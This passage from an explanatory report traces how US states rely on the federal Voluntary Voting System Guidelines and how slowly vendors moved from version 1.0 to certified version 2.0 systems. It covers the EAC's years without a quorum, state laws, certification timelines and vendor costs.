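The constitutional argument against rolling references is that state constitutions give the power to make laws to the legislature. If a statute adopts whatever the EAC approves next, three federal commissioners can change what the state requires without a vote by any state legislator. Courts in some states have accepted references to existing federal texts but refused to enforce references to future ones. Others have avoided the problem by treating a rolling reference as a fixed one that covers only the version in force when the legislature passed the law.

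The objection concerns what the legislature may do under the state constitution, so it still applies even though the federal guidelines are voluntary and the EAC may have no power to impose them on a state.

A better reply is that the legislature has already made the important decision by requiring voting machines to pass an independent test against standards written by experts. The guidelines fill in technical details that few legislators could judge, and the legislature can repeal the requirement at any time. States similarly require doctors to have a degree from an accredited medical school, even though the accrediting body can change its criteria without asking the states.

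How convincing this is depends on how much authority state officials keep. In Wisconsin, California and Connecticut, federal guidelines inform or limit a decision that state officials still make. Wisconsin's election commission may certify equipment "regardless of whether" the EAC has approved it. California's secretary of state adopts the state's standards, so a new federal version takes effect there only if the state adopts it. Under Connecticut's law, the secretary "may approve" a machine that meets current federal standards, which leaves room to refuse.

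New Mexico is more exposed to the objection. Its certification committee may recommend a system only if it complies with the most recent federal guidelines, so a vote in Washington can directly narrow which systems the committee may recommend. Arizona's reliance on laboratories has much the same effect in practice, but it might be easier to defend in court because the statute makes approval depend on the fact that a laboratory has passed the machine and doesn't adopt future federal guidelines as state law.

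We can't tell from the laws whether their drafters were worried about any of this. Kentucky's 36-month exception gives its state board some discretion, but the instruction to consider the cost of upgrading suggests a more practical motive.

### What states gain from the program

The most obvious benefit is that a state doesn't have to build a full testing program. The EAC's 2025 guide says HAVA lets states buy certified systems "without the added expense of independent testing and certification". Shanton likewise describes the federal program as an alternative to testing the same basic requirements state by state.

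Judging by the fees in state law, many states are set up to do little testing. Kansas charges a vendor $250 toward an examination. New Jersey charges $450 for a voting machine and pays each of its three examiners $150. Michigan charges $1,500 for a new system, and Ohio $2,400. These fees don't always cover the whole examination, and several states bill the vendor for the rest. But even the highest fee is a small fraction of what laboratory testing already cost in 2001.

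Vendors usually pay for testing, so much of the direct saving from a shared program goes to them. Without one, they might have to pay for the same basic tests in dozens of states. States save mainly on staff and expertise. They can also combine their own tests with the federal ones. A draft of the EAC's *Testing and Certification Program Manual Version 3.1* (2024) allows a state to have an accredited laboratory test a system against the state's own rules during federal testing.

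Certification probably also offers officials political protection. If a machine fails on election night, a county clerk who bought a certified model can point out that it passed a federal test, while a clerk who bought an uncertified one has to defend the choice alone. This is an inference from the officials' position and is hard to measure, but the protection would apply whether or not state law required the certificate.

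Federal money explains less of why states wrote the guidelines into their laws than it appears to. HAVA paid states to replace punch-card and lever machines, and the replacements had to satisfy the mandatory list in section 301. It also gave states further grants to meet the act's mandatory requirements. To receive these, a state had to submit a plan that included how it would adopt voting-system guidelines consistent with section 301. Neither grant required a system certified to the VVSG.

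The timing would have made such a condition nearly impossible anyway. The EAC adopted its first guidelines only weeks before the mandatory requirements took effect in January 2006. States that wanted new machines in time had to order them before any vendor could test a product against the guidelines.

West Virginia later set up a loan program for counties that still had punch-card or lever machines. The state reduces a county's maximum loan by the amount of federal money forfeited because the county missed the January 2006 deadline. So HAVA's grants gave counties a strong reason to replace old technology, and many bought new equipment at about the same time, but the grants did much less to make states require the voluntary guidelines.

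States have even less outside help with the next round of purchases. SCTESNC (2026), an abstract for a conference on state testing of election systems, predicts that states and localities will replace more than half of the country's voting equipment between 2026 and 2032. It warns that without federal funding they will bear the cost alone, and that the new equipment may not have version 2.0 certificates.

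### Certified machines in states that don't require them

The EAC's staff cautioned in 2009 that their categories covered written law, not policy or practice. They wrote that some states had long relied on national certification although no statute or regulation required it. Texas is a clear example, since its officials treat EAC certification as a minimum even though the statute doesn't plainly require it.

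ES&S states that its systems in use today are certified to version 1.0, and it makes no exception for states without a federal requirement. This fits CRS's account of vendors designing their products around the federal program. However, the statement is the company's description of its own products and doesn't list the software releases in each county, so it doesn't prove that every machine matches a certificate.

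For that reason, the 13 states that the EAC lists under the HAVA minimum are a poor estimate of how many states use uncertified equipment. Their counties may well buy the same machines as counties in Ohio or Delaware. The ES&S statement also shows the limit of this effect, because the certificates it describes are for version 1.0, whether or not the state has a legal requirement.

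## Version 1.1, adopted in 2015 and passed over by vendors

The Election Assistance Commission intended version 1.0, which ES&S's machines still meet, to be temporary. In a Federal Register notice, it called version 1.0 "an interim set of guidelines" and promised a redesigned version 2. The redesign would change voting systems too much for vendors to build and test them in time for the 2006 elections. The commissioners did not adopt version 2 until 2021. In between, they adopted only version 1.1, a smaller update that vendors passed over.

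### How a redesign became a revision

The EAC's technical committee delivered its redesign in August 2007. The EAC wanted requirements that laboratories could test more precisely and that better covered security and how voters use the equipment. The draft included usability benchmarks, which set minimum scores for trials with voters. The committee also began work on a common data format so that equipment from different vendors could exchange data.

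By May 2008, the Election Assistance Commission (EAC) had received more than 3,000 comments on the draft, according to an archived copy of its *Voluntary Voting System Guidelines* web page. It then decided to revise the 2005 text instead. The agency explained in its *FAQs on Proposed VVSG 1.1 (2005 VVSG revision)* that it could make some of the suggested improvements immediately and saw no reason to hold them for a later version.

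Jessica Myers of the Election Assistance Commission's certification staff described version 1.1 to the commissioners at the *Public Meeting* (2015). Staff and NIST had taken the parts of the 2007 draft that were most needed and easiest to fit into the existing text. These included requirements on paper trails, cryptography, reliability and accuracy, and most of the human factors material except the usability benchmarks. They mainly wanted to make testing clearer and faster, and vendors would not have to rethink their machines.

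Shanton attributes the reduced scope partly to the departure of commissioners in 2009 and 2010. The dates suggest this was a secondary reason at most, because the EAC published the smaller revision for comment on June 1, 2009, eighteen months before it lost its quorum.

### Four years without a quorum

That first round brought 244 comments, and staff dealt with all but seven. Those seven raised five policy questions, which staff put to the three sitting commissioners in September 2010. The commissioners had to agree unanimously, but they never voted. Commissioner Gracia Hillman resigned that December, leaving the EAC without a quorum. A year later it had no commissioners, an official told an EAC roundtable (Election Assistance Commission, 2012). The Senate confirmed three new commissioners in December 2014, and they took office the next month.

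Election Assistance Commission staff kept certifying systems while the commission lacked a quorum. The commission's *Certified Voting Systems* (2026), dated January 7, 2026, lists 18 certificates from that period. Staff also kept working on version 1.1. They added their answers to laboratories' questions about unclear requirements and held a second comment period from September 2012 to January 2013. It drew 701 comments, 366 of them on passages that weren't open for comment.

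Accrediting a new laboratory takes a vote of the EAC's commissioners, and the agency had none at the time. Pro V&V, a small company in Huntsville, Alabama, passed its first NIST and EAC audits in February 2012. In September the EAC told the company that it had met every requirement and that its papers would be ready when there were commissioners to vote. Pro V&V hired a lawyer and appealed to members of Congress, without success. It stayed in business by testing equipment for states and localities. The new commissioners accredited it at their first meeting, on February 24, 2015, three years after it passed the audits.

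The delay probably hurt Pro V&V more than it hurt vendors. Brian Hancock, who ran the certification program, told the commissioners that the two accredited laboratories had been able to handle the work. He still thought a third was crucial, because if one of the two left, the other would have a monopoly.

### California's 2013 law

Until October 2013, California required electronic voting systems to have federal certification before the state would examine them. The law that ended this requirement, printed in the California Legislature's *Certification of voting systems* (2013), declares that the secretary of state should certify systems "independent of voluntary federal qualification or certification". Any state standards the secretary adopted had to meet or exceed the federal guidelines. Until those standards were in place, the law made the August 2012 draft of version 1.1 the state's standard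 wherever it didn't conflict with California's election code. The draft had legal force in California more than a year before the federal agency could adopt version 1.1.

The lack of a quorum was only one of the stated reasons. The bill's author, State Senator Alex Padilla, mainly wanted counties to be able to develop and own their voting systems, according to the Assembly Committee on Elections and Redistricting's *Bill Analysis* (2013). Los Angeles County, which sponsored the bill, was designing its own system because commercial products didn't suit an electorate of its size. The argument about the EAC came from the nonprofit Verified Voting, which wrote that California could no longer get better federal standards and that vendors "do not know what to design to".

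The committee's analyst also reported arguments for keeping federal testing. Federal testing assures states that a system has met certain requirements before they begin their own tests, and the EAC inspects the laboratories and publishes their reports. The requirement to meet or exceed the federal guidelines was a concession to these arguments. But the law also repealed California's duty to report voting system defects to the EAC, so other states could benefit less from California's testing.

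According to its list, the EAC certified a new ES&S system in May 2013 and a modified Dominion system in July, less than a month before the committee's hearing. These certifications weaken the analyst's claim that the EAC could not approve new systems in a timely manner without commissioners. Verified Voting's narrower complaint was accurate, since the missing votes stopped new standards and new laboratories.

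California also protected equipment already in use. Any system the state had approved before 2014 stayed legal, subject to its existing conditions.

### Adoption without certificates

The commissioners adopted version 1.1 unanimously on March 31, 2015, five weeks after their first meeting, and vendors could use it immediately. In January 2016 the commissioners decided that any new system would have to meet version 1.1 from July 6, 2017, according to the Election Assistance Commission's *VVSG 1.1 Coverage* (2016). But vendors could still have modifications of their existing 1.0 systems tested to version 1.0.

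By November 2017 the EAC had certified no systems to version 1.1. GAO's *Voting Equipment Use and Replacement* (April 2018) reports that one vendor had started testing to it and then withdrawn. GAO attributed the lack of certifications to the time it takes to introduce new guidelines and develop tests for them. That explanation was reasonable four months after the closing date, but it became less convincing each year. In 2023 Shanton found that the EAC had never certified a system to version 1.1.

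The Election Assistance Commission's January 2026 list has 88 voting system certificates, none of them to version 1.1. Of these, 81 are to version 1.0, five to the 2002 standards and two to version 2.0. The dates of the 81 show that little changed when version 1.0 closed to new systems.

| Date of certificate | Version 1.0 | Version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Before the adoption of version 1.1 | 17 | Not available |
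| March 31, 2015, to July 5, 2017 | 15 | 0 |
| From July 6, 2017 | 49 | 0 |

The Election Assistance Commission (EAC) has caused some confusion about whether any system was certified to version 1.1. Its web page for election officials, *Voluntary Voting System Guidelines (VVSG) Migration* (2025), refers to "VVSG 1.0 and 1.1 certified voting systems". The page explains what happens to systems certified under older versions, and it groups these two because the EAC stopped taking applications for both on the same day in November 2023. It names no system certified to version 1.1.

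### A vendor's costs and benefits

Suppose a vendor in 2016 has a system certified to version 1.0 and wants to sell it with a better scanner. The vendor can submit the change as a modification under version 1.0 or seek a new certificate under version 1.1. Hancock told the commissioners in 2015 that most modifications should take three to six months, and a new system nine months to a year if it arrived ready. The dollar figures below are invented.

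| Cost to the vendor | Modification under 1.0 | New certificate under 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Redesign to meet the guidelines | None | $3 million |
| Testing | $0.3 million | $1.5 million |
| Profit lost while waiting | $0.5 million | $1.5 million |
| Total | $0.8 million | $6 million |

The new certificate costs $5.2 million more, so it is worth having only if it brings in more than that from buyers who would refuse the same machine with a 1.0 certificate.

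There were very few such buyers. South Dakota's rule called for version 1.1, but the state is a small market. California had made the draft its interim standard, but vendors there needed state approval, which they could get without a federal certificate. GAO reports that in May 2017 Utah stopped requiring a federal certificate and began to accept an accredited laboratory's finding as an alternative.

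The redesign figure may be too high. Myers told the commissioners that most vendors submitting systems had also been asking laboratories to test them against the draft of version 1.1, although the EAC could certify them only to version 1.0. So some machines may meet parts of version 1.1 without being certified to it. But even if the redesign cost nothing, the vendor in the example would still need $2.2 million in extra profit to justify the new certificate.

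The example also leaves out the risk of failure. One vendor told GAO it had spent over $12 million on a new system before learning of serious obstacles to certification, and it withdrew the system. EAC officials called this uncommon and said the system had not been ready. Still, the risk gave companies good reason to avoid a full test when they could.

A 1.1 certificate was also likely to go out of date quickly. At the February 2015 meeting, Commissioner Thomas Hicks said that work on the next set of standards should start as soon as version 1.1 was in place. That work did start then, and by 2017 the EAC expected to adopt version 2.0 in the first half of 2018. A vendor planning an expensive redesign could reasonably wait for version 2.0.

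A newcomer had no certified system to modify, so after July 2017 it could get a federal certificate only under version 1.1. The exemption therefore favored established companies. Clear Ballot's first certificate on the list dates from February 2018, but it is for version 1.0. The list doesn't give application dates, so the company may have applied before the deadline.

### The missing quorum and the exemption

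The missing quorum explains much of the delay before 2015, but not all of it. The EAC had the 2007 recommendations for more than three years before it lost its quorum, and it adopted nothing in that time. The lack of commissioners also can't explain what vendors did after March 2015, when they were free to choose version 1.1. Some of the first certificates after that date were for systems already in testing. Verity, which Hart InterCivic (2015) advertised as all-new, received its 1.0 certificate six weeks after the vote. But testing already under way in March 2015 can't account for the 49 certificates issued after the closing date.

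The exemption for modifications explains those certificates better. A vendor could keep improving a product for years without presenting it as a new system. Hart took Verity from 1.0 to 2.7 this way, and the EAC certified each listed release to the 2005 guidelines. The exemption also let vendors fix faults without bringing the whole system up to the new guidelines.

However, vendors had moved to new guidelines before, despite a similar allowance. The EAC stopped accepting new systems for testing to the 2002 standards in December 2007, yet the list includes three modifications certified to those standards in 2012. Vendors probably moved that time because they had few or no certified systems to modify when the 2002 standards closed. The federal program was new in 2007, and the earliest certificate on the list dates from February 2009. By July 2017, by contrast, five companies had systems certified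 to version 1.0.

The years without a quorum gave the largest vendors time to get a new generation of equipment certified to version 1.0, and the exemption then let them stay on that version. At the end of 2010, only two small vendors, MicroVote and Unisyn, had a listed system certified to it. Dominion got its first in 2012, ES&S in 2013 and Hart in 2015. If the commissioners had adopted version 1.1 at the end of 2010 with the same 18-month transition, new systems could not have been certified to version 1.0 after mid-2012. Hart would almost certainly have had to build Verity to version 1.1, and ES&S might have had to do the same with its new system.

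By December 2020, the Election Assistance Commission (EAC)'s *Voluntary Voting System Guidelines* page offered a document on moving directly from version 1.0 to version 2.0. When the EAC closed the older versions in 2023, it exempted only maintenance, such as security patches and replacements for obsolete parts.

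## Version 2.0, from adoption in 2021 to polling places in 2026

Version 2.0 is the redesign that the EAC promised in 2005. The commissioners adopted it in February 2021. Unlike version 1.1, it has attracted vendors; three have taken systems through testing, and three more have applied. But the EAC took more than four years after adoption to issue the first certificate, and in November 2026 probably fewer than 1% of voters used a system certified to version 2.0.

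### What version 2.0 requires

The 15 principles are short statements of what a voting system should do. Some are about voters, who should have equal access to the system, vote in private, and be able to mark, check and cast their ballots as they intend. Others are about design. For example, outsiders should be able to understand how the system works, and it should be able to exchange data with other equipment. The largest group is about security and auditing, and includes ballot secrecy, physical protection, control over who can log in, and records that reveal tampering.

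Each principle has requirements specific enough to test. VotingWorks' *Supported VVSG 2.0 Functionality* (2025), a nonprofit vendor's checklist for its own system, shows how they are numbered. Principle 1 covers design, and guideline 1.1 under it calls for systems that follow commonly accepted specifications for running elections. Under that guideline, requirement 1.1.1-B covers split precincts, where a district boundary runs through a precinct and voters on either side need different ballots. The vendor marks each requirement that its system implements, and the laboratory checks those claims.

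The most important security requirement is software independence. A voting system is software-independent if an undetected error or change in its software cannot cause an undetectable change in the result. Suppose 1,000 people vote, 520 for Garcia and 480 for Lee, and a bug switches 60 of Garcia's votes to Lee. The machine reports that Lee won, 540 to 460. A recount will repeat the wrong total if the machine stores votes only in memory, but a hand count will show that Garcia won if each voter has checked a paper ballot.

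The requirement doesn't make the software correct, and it works only if voters read their ballots and officials audit them. Version 2.0 also allows a cryptographic method of checking the count, but the Hart and Smartmatic systems that the EAC certified in 2025 both use paper. Version 1.0 allowed machines that gave voters no paper record to check.

Many states had moved away from such machines before anyone could buy a 2.0 system. The number of states where jurisdictions used some form of direct recording machine as their main polling-place equipment fell from 22 in 2014 to eight in 2024, according to Brennan Center and Verified Voting's *Costs for Replacing Voting Equipment in 2024* (2024). Some direct recording machines print a paper record, so these figures don't measure software independence exactly, but they suggest that the requirement partly formalized a change states and counties were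 already making.

Hart InterCivic's Verity Vanguard, the first system certified to version 2.0, is an example of the standard in practice. According to the EAC's *Certificate of Conformance Hart Verity Vanguard 1.0* (2025), its ballot-marking device prints the voter's choices in plain text, with no barcode, so the scanner reads the same words the voter can read. Another device lets voters mark, verify and cast a ballot without touching the paper, which helps people with limited use of their hands.

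### Why staff cannot update the requirements

In 2016 the drafting committee planned to let staff revise the detailed requirements. Only the commissioners can adopt the guidelines, so the plan depended on treating the requirements as separate from the guidelines.

The plan to let staff rewrite the requirements without a vote was hard to defend legally, because the requirements determine what a vendor must build. A laboratory can't test a machine against only the principle that it should be auditable. Staff could therefore have changed nearly everything that matters in the document. The EAC dropped the plan over these legal doubts, so even a small technical correction still has to go to the commissioners.

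Staff can still adjust the test assertions, which had reached version 1.3 by the time a laboratory tested Vanguard. They can also issue formal interpretations when a vendor or laboratory finds a requirement ambiguous, which is an improvement on the unwritten interpretations laboratories made in the 1990s. But they can't use an interpretation to replace an outdated requirement.

### From adoption to the first voters

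When the commissioners adopted version 2.0, six vendors issued a joint statement, ES&S's *VVSG 2.0 Industry Statement* (2021). They wrote that the new version would "eventually establish new benchmarks," gave no dates for products, and advised election offices to ask their own suppliers about timing.

The table follows Vanguard, the first system to go through each stage. Most of the dates come from the laboratory's *Hart InterCivic Verity Vanguard 1.0 Voting System Test Report* (Santos, 2025) and the EAC's *The Road to Widespread Deployment of Next Generation VVSG 2.0-Certified Voting Systems* (2026), which was written with help from the Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank.

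| Date | Event | Months since adoption | Months since previous event |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2021 | Commissioners adopt version 2.0 | 0 | – |
| December 2022 | EAC accredits the first laboratory for version 2.0 | 22 | 22 |
| February 2023 | First vendor applies for a 2.0 certificate | 24 | 2 |
| May 2024 | Laboratory begins reviewing and testing Vanguard | 39 | 15 |
| April 2025 | Testing ends | 50 | 11 |
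| July 2025 | EAC certifies Vanguard 1.0 | 53 | 3 |
| March 2026 | Probable first use in a federal election, in Mississippi | 61 | 8 |
| April 2026 | Texas becomes the sixth state to approve Vanguard | 62 | 1 |
| November 2026 | Six Virginia jurisdictions due to start using it | 69 | 7 |

The Mississippi date is an inference. Hart InterCivic's *Rankin County, Mississippi Will be the First in the U.S. to Use*, a press release issued beforehand, said the county would be the first to use Vanguard in both federal and state elections. The occasion was probably Mississippi's congressional primaries in March 2026. The wording does not rule out earlier use in a local election somewhere else.

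Rankin County, the first customer, is in Mississippi, which the EAC lists among the states that require no part of the voluntary program. Hart announced the county's choice before it announced that any state had certified Vanguard. So state law apparently had little to do with the first known use of 2.0 equipment in a federal election. The county chose the product, and Hart used the federal certificate to promote it.

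Hart InterCivic's *Virginia and Hart Celebrate a New VVSG 2.0 Chapter with Verity Vanguard®* lists the six Virginia jurisdictions: Campbell, Floyd, King and Queen, Richmond and Rockbridge counties, and the city of Lexington. Richmond County is a small rural county, separate from the state capital. Alexandria and King George County planned to follow in 2027.

### The wait for a laboratory and for new designs

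No vendor could get a 2.0 certificate until a laboratory was accredited to test its system, which took 22 months. A new version needs agreed test methods, and laboratories must be accredited for it. The EAC had four commissioners throughout, so a missing quorum doesn't explain the wait.

Vendors could work on their designs in the meantime, so we can't add the time for redesign to the time for accreditation. The first application arrived only two months after the first accreditation, so at least one vendor was nearly ready by then. An earlier accreditation would probably have let it apply sooner.

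ES&S, the largest vendor, applied for its first 2.0 certificate on December 8, 2025, according to EAC's *EVS 7.0.0.0* (2026). That was 58 months after adoption and three years after a laboratory was available, so the laboratories did not cause the delay. The EAC suggests that larger manufacturers may move more slowly because they must support existing systems and customers while developing new systems. ES&S presents its timing as a strategy of introducing compatible parts gradually so that customers don't have to replace everything at once.

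Both explanations are plausible, and both are about priorities. ES&S had many customers using version 1.0 systems and could keep supporting them. If the EAC had accredited a laboratory on the day it adopted version 2.0, Hart might have finished up to 22 months earlier, but most ES&S customers would probably have waited just as long.

### What happened during testing

SLI Compliance, a laboratory in Colorado, reviewed and tested Vanguard from May 14, 2024, to April 24, 2025. Its staff read the source code and the technical documents, then tested each component, the whole system and its security. A subcontractor, Element Materials Technology, ran the hardware tests for hazards such as lightning, power surges and electromagnetic interference.

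SLI told the EAC that it may assess a system against about 1,200 requirements. Many apply to several components, so testing a new system can take 6,000 to 8,000 individual tests. Vanguard has four kinds of polling-place device as well as software for preparing ballots, scanning them centrally and reporting results. Testing it reportedly took more than 6,000 staff hours, equivalent to three or four people working full time for the eleven months.

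The EAC's review was much shorter. Santos dated the laboratory's first draft report May 5, 2025, and revised it twice that month in response to EAC comments. A fourth version followed on June 17. The certificate is dated July 3, though the EAC's public list gives July 7. Even if the EAC had approved the first draft on the day it arrived, Hart would have saved only two months.

The final steps can take longer. The EAC approved the sixth revision of Smartmatic's test report on September 10, 2025, according to EAC's *Approval of Smartmatic VSR1 2.1 Test Report* (2025). The vendor then had to complete the official software build and the other closing steps, and the EAC issued the certificate eleven weeks after the approval.

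Vendors typically pay a laboratory about $1 million to test a new system, according to people the EAC interviewed. Without adjusting for inflation, that is nearly nine times the combined 2001 fees for testing voting equipment and election management software.

The laboratory fee is still small compared with the price of the machines. The EAC estimates that replacing all the country's voting equipment with 2.0 systems in 2028 would cost about $2.71 billion. Testing one new system from each of ten vendors would cost less than half a percent of that in total. The fee can matter to a small company, but redesign and lost time are probably bigger obstacles for the industry.

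### State approval and county budgets

Hart InterCivic applied to Washington State for certification of Verity Vanguard 1.0 on July 8, 2025, one day after the certification date listed by the EAC (*Application for Certification of Verity Vanguard 1.0*, 2025). Washington became the first state to certify the system, and Hart InterCivic's *Washington Sets National Benchmark with First Vanguard™ Certification and First County Adoptions* names Chelan and Douglas as the first counties in the state to choose it.

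Texas took longer, approving Vanguard in April 2026, nine months after the federal certificate. State examiners spent only three days of that time testing it, September 16–18, 2025, and one of them completed his report on October 25 (Mechler (2025), in *Voting System Examination of Hart InterCivic Verity Vanguard 1.0*).

Such a delay affected Luzerne County, Pennsylvania, which agreed in September 2025 to lease Vanguard for five years at $574,000 a year. Hart had asked Pennsylvania for certification in August 2025, but the state was still reviewing its examiners' reports when the county had to prepare for the primary on May 19, 2026, according to The Dallas Post's *Luzerne County’s new voting equipment not yet certified by state as required*.

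The county couldn't go back to its old Dominion machines, because their support contract had expired and the county had started to clear them out. It planned to use Hart's older Verity system for the primary instead. Its election director, Emily Cook, said Hart would have to train the staff twice and take over ballot design and programming for that election.

Most counties haven't reached this stage, because they don't need new machines yet. Jurisdictions have historically replaced equipment after about 9.7 years, according to the EAC. Without replacements, the average machine will be about 9.3 years old at the 2028 presidential election.

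Even if every purchase from January 2028 were a 2.0 system, and counties replaced a tenth of the country's equipment each year, only about half of the equipment would meet version 2.0 at the end of 2032, nearly twelve years after adoption. Actual purchases come in waves, often when federal money is available, so the date could move by several years.

### What counties can buy now

By August 2026, four systems had either received a 2.0 certificate or completed testing.

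| System | Vendor | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Verity Vanguard 1.0 | Hart InterCivic | Certified July 2025 |
| VSR1 2.1 | Smartmatic | Certified November 2025 |
| Verity Vanguard 1.1 | Hart InterCivic | Certified June 2026 |
| VxSuite 4.0 | VotingWorks | Test report approved August 2026 |

The EAC accepted VotingWorks's application to test VxSuite 4.0 in February 2025 (EAC's *Approval of VotingWorks VotingWorks VxSuite 4.0 Testing Application Package* (2025)). It approved the test report on August 27, 2026, which left only the software build and some paperwork before certification (EAC's *Approval of VotingWorks VxSuite 4.0 Test Report* (2026)). By late November the EAC no longer listed VxSuite 4.0 among the systems in testing, so it has probably issued the certificate.

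The approval came after the commissioners were removed, and the EAC also accepted new applications in October and November. Certification has therefore continued without a quorum, as it did between 2010 and 2014.

Buyers have less choice than the number of certificates suggests. Vanguard 1.1 is an update to a product already on the list. Smartmatic's system is certified for a narrower range of uses. EAC's *Certificate of Conformance Smartmatic VSR1 2.1* (2025) doesn't cover open primaries, ranked-choice contests or recall elections. It covers up to 1,000 precincts and four languages, while Hart's covers 3,000 precincts and 19 languages. Virginia holds open primaries, so the Smartmatic system, as certified, wouldn't meet its counties' needs.

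The largest vendors are still in testing or waiting to start. EAC's *Voting Systems Under Test* (2026) lists seven 2.0 applications:

- three from ES&S, for EVS 7.0, 7.1 and 7.2;
- Frontier 1.0 from Liberty Vote, the company that bought Dominion;
- Optio 1.0 from Unisyn;
- updates to Hart's and VotingWorks' systems.

The EAC had approved test plans for EVS 7.0, Frontier and Optio but was still reviewing the applications for the other two ES&S systems. Clear Ballot and MicroVote, which both signed the 2021 statement, have no 2.0 application on the list.

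VotingWorks' experience gives a rough idea of how long ES&S may take. The EAC approved the test report for VxSuite about 18 months after accepting the application. It accepted the application for EVS 7.0 in March 2026, so at the same pace it would approve that test report around September 2027. If Texas then took nine months, as it did with Vanguard, its counties could buy the system in about June 2028. Few would want to introduce new machines that close to a presidential election.

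A later version of a certified system can be certified faster than the first. Hart applied for Vanguard 1.1 on August 7, 2025. The EAC accepted the application in November and certified the system seven months later, in June 2026, according to EAC's *Verity Vanguard 1.1* (2026). Once vendors have a certified 2.0 product, keeping it current should be much easier than getting the first version approved.

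### How many voters use it

Hart's announcements allow a rough estimate of how many people vote on 2.0 equipment. They list nine jurisdictions that had chosen Vanguard for use by November 2026 or adopted it without giving a starting date: Rankin County, the two Washington counties and the six in Virginia. Together they had about 400,000 residents in the 2020 census, roughly 0.1 percent of the US population.

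The estimate assumes that all nine went ahead on time. It leaves out any customers that Hart InterCivic didn't announce and any that Smartmatic or VotingWorks may have had. But the true number would have to be more than eight times the estimate to reach 1 percent. Hart says more than 800 jurisdictions use its older Verity system.

The ES&S systems now in use have version 1.0 certificates, but the company's *Voluntary Voting System Guidelines (VVSG) Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) describes some of their parts as compatible with version 2.0. Some voters may therefore already benefit from version 2.0 without using a system certified to it. The word "compatible" doesn't show how much they benefit, because it is the vendor's own description. A full certificate requires a laboratory to test all the parts together.

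### How the EAC retires an old version

Under its 2022 lifecycle policy, the EAC moves from one version to the next by deprecating the old one. The agency stops certifying new systems to the old version, but systems already certified to it keep their certificates, and counties can go on using them. The EAC deprecated version 1.0 in November 2023.

Vendors can still change a 1.0 system for five reasons, which ES&S lists as:

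- security updates;
- bug fixes;
- replacement of commercial parts that have reached the end of their life;
- changes in a jurisdiction's rules;
- the addition of components that meet version 2.0.

The final item goes beyond maintenance. A vendor could sell a county a new scanner built to version 2.0, connect it to the county's existing 1.0 system and keep the 1.0 certificate. This spreads the cost of an upgrade over several purchases and reduces the pressure on the vendor to finish a complete 2.0 system.

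The policy is still stricter than the one that let vendors skip version 1.1, because a vendor that wants to add a new component now has to build it to the newer guidelines. That may be one reason version 2.0 has attracted applications. ES&S, Liberty Vote and Unisyn all entered the program after the 2023 closing. That timing is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it, because the vendors' equipment was also getting older and buyers could see that Hart had a newer certificate.

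The Election Assistance Commission has kept issuing 1.0 certificates, to ES&S in July 2024, Dominion in February 2025 and Clear Ballot in November 2025. Some of the applications may date from before the closing. Clear Ballot again chose version 1.0 for its next release, ClearVote 2.6, which was still on the list of applications in November 2026, three years after the closing.

Removal from the active list is a separate step with little practical effect. Under a January 2026 policy, described in the EAC's *NOC 26-01* (2026), the agency removes a system when no jurisdiction uses it and its manufacturer no longer supports it. The EAC calls this an administrative step and doesn't treat the old certificate as invalid, and no county has to give up a machine because of it.

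### Older machines and the need for stability

Critics of this system complain that slow certification keeps weaker machines in use. A county that needs a new system before its vendor can supply a 2.0 product will probably buy a 1.0 system, tested against guidelines from 2005, and keep it for about ten years. Slow testing also means that new products contain aging parts. Vanguard was certified in July 2025 with a 2021 edition of Windows 10.

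Old equipment is also hard to repair. In Louisiana, some voters in the 2026 primary used machines older than themselves, and officials took parts from broken machines to fix others, according to NPR's *Replacing aging U.S. voting equipment will take years and billions of dollars*. Secretary of State Nancy Landry told state senators that nobody makes the replacement parts anymore. But Louisiana's machines were old long before version 2.0 existed, so its difficulties reflect state purchasing more than federal certification.

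Officials have good reasons to avoid changing equipment. They have to train poll workers, prepare ballots and test every machine on a fixed schedule, and a late change can introduce errors. Luzerne County had to arrange a temporary system and two rounds of training because one approval was late. A county that bought machines in 2020 would also waste about half their useful life if it had to replace them in 2025.

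Version 2.0 has stricter requirements, but few elections have used it, so there is little evidence yet on how much safer the new systems are in practice. Cook told her board that the older and newer Hart systems were "not exceptionally different" in their inner workings. Her comment isn't conclusive, because she was speaking as an election official who had seen both, not as a security tester, but it is a reason not to assume that every 1.0 system is far behind its successor.

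Judging by the age of the machines, the delay seems to have done less damage so far than its length implies. If the average machine will be 9.3 years old in November 2028, counties bought the typical one in 2019, two years before the commissioners adopted version 2.0. Faster certification would have helped counties that bought between 2021 and 2025, but most of the others would have kept what they had. The risk is greater in the years to 2032, when more than half of the equipment comes up for replacement.

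Stability is a good argument for letting counties keep machines they already own, but a much weaker one for a county that is replacing everything, since its staff will have to learn a new system anyway. States could require 2.0 certificates for complete replacements and leave existing machines alone. But if they did so before ES&S and Liberty Vote finished testing, many counties could buy only from Hart, or perhaps Hart and VotingWorks, and would have little power to negotiate the price.

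## The influence of vendors and test laboratories on the guidelines

Vendors largely determine when a new version of the guidelines reaches voters, because nobody can vote on a 2.0 system until a vendor builds one. Critics of the EAC say that vendors also have too much influence over what the guidelines require and how strictly laboratories test systems against them. This is usually called regulatory capture, where a rule-making body serves the businesses it regulates instead of the public.

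An agency that never asked manufacturers what they could build would risk writing requirements that no product met, so contact with vendors doesn't prove capture. Better evidence would be text that changed in the vendors' favor without a good technical reason, meetings that other interested people couldn't attend, or testing that let weak products through.

### The wireless requirement before and after

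Some voting machines contain modems that send unofficial results to the county office on election night. Many off-the-shelf computer parts also come with wireless chips. Security experts worry that attackers could use either to reach a machine without touching it. In October 2018, thirty experts asked the EAC and the Department of Homeland Security to discourage states from using wireless modems, according to Axios' *Experts press DHS, EAC on wireless links in election machines* (2018). The next year, when the EAC took comments on the principles of version 2.0, it received thousands of emails with subject lines such as "ban wireless".

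The EAC published its draft requirements in March 2020 and adopted the final version in February 2021. The table compares some of the passages critics objected to. It draws on the court opinion in a later lawsuit, LAW.co's *Stark v. United States Election Assistance Commission* (2026).

| Subject | Draft, March 2020 | Final text, February 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Wireless connections | Systems "must not be capable of" making them | The same, with the added words "as provided in this section" |
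| Wireless hardware | A separate section on documentation lists three ways to disable wireless, one of which is removing the hardware | The main requirement includes this list and a new sentence allowing hardware that cannot be used |
| Outside networks and devices | Systems must not be "capable of" connecting | Systems must not be "configured to" connect |
| Logs of devices plugged in or removed | All devices | Only devices that voters use |
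| Durability | Ten years of normal use | Other durability rules, plus the vendor's estimate of replacement rates |
| Advertising and logos on ballots | Banned | No ban |

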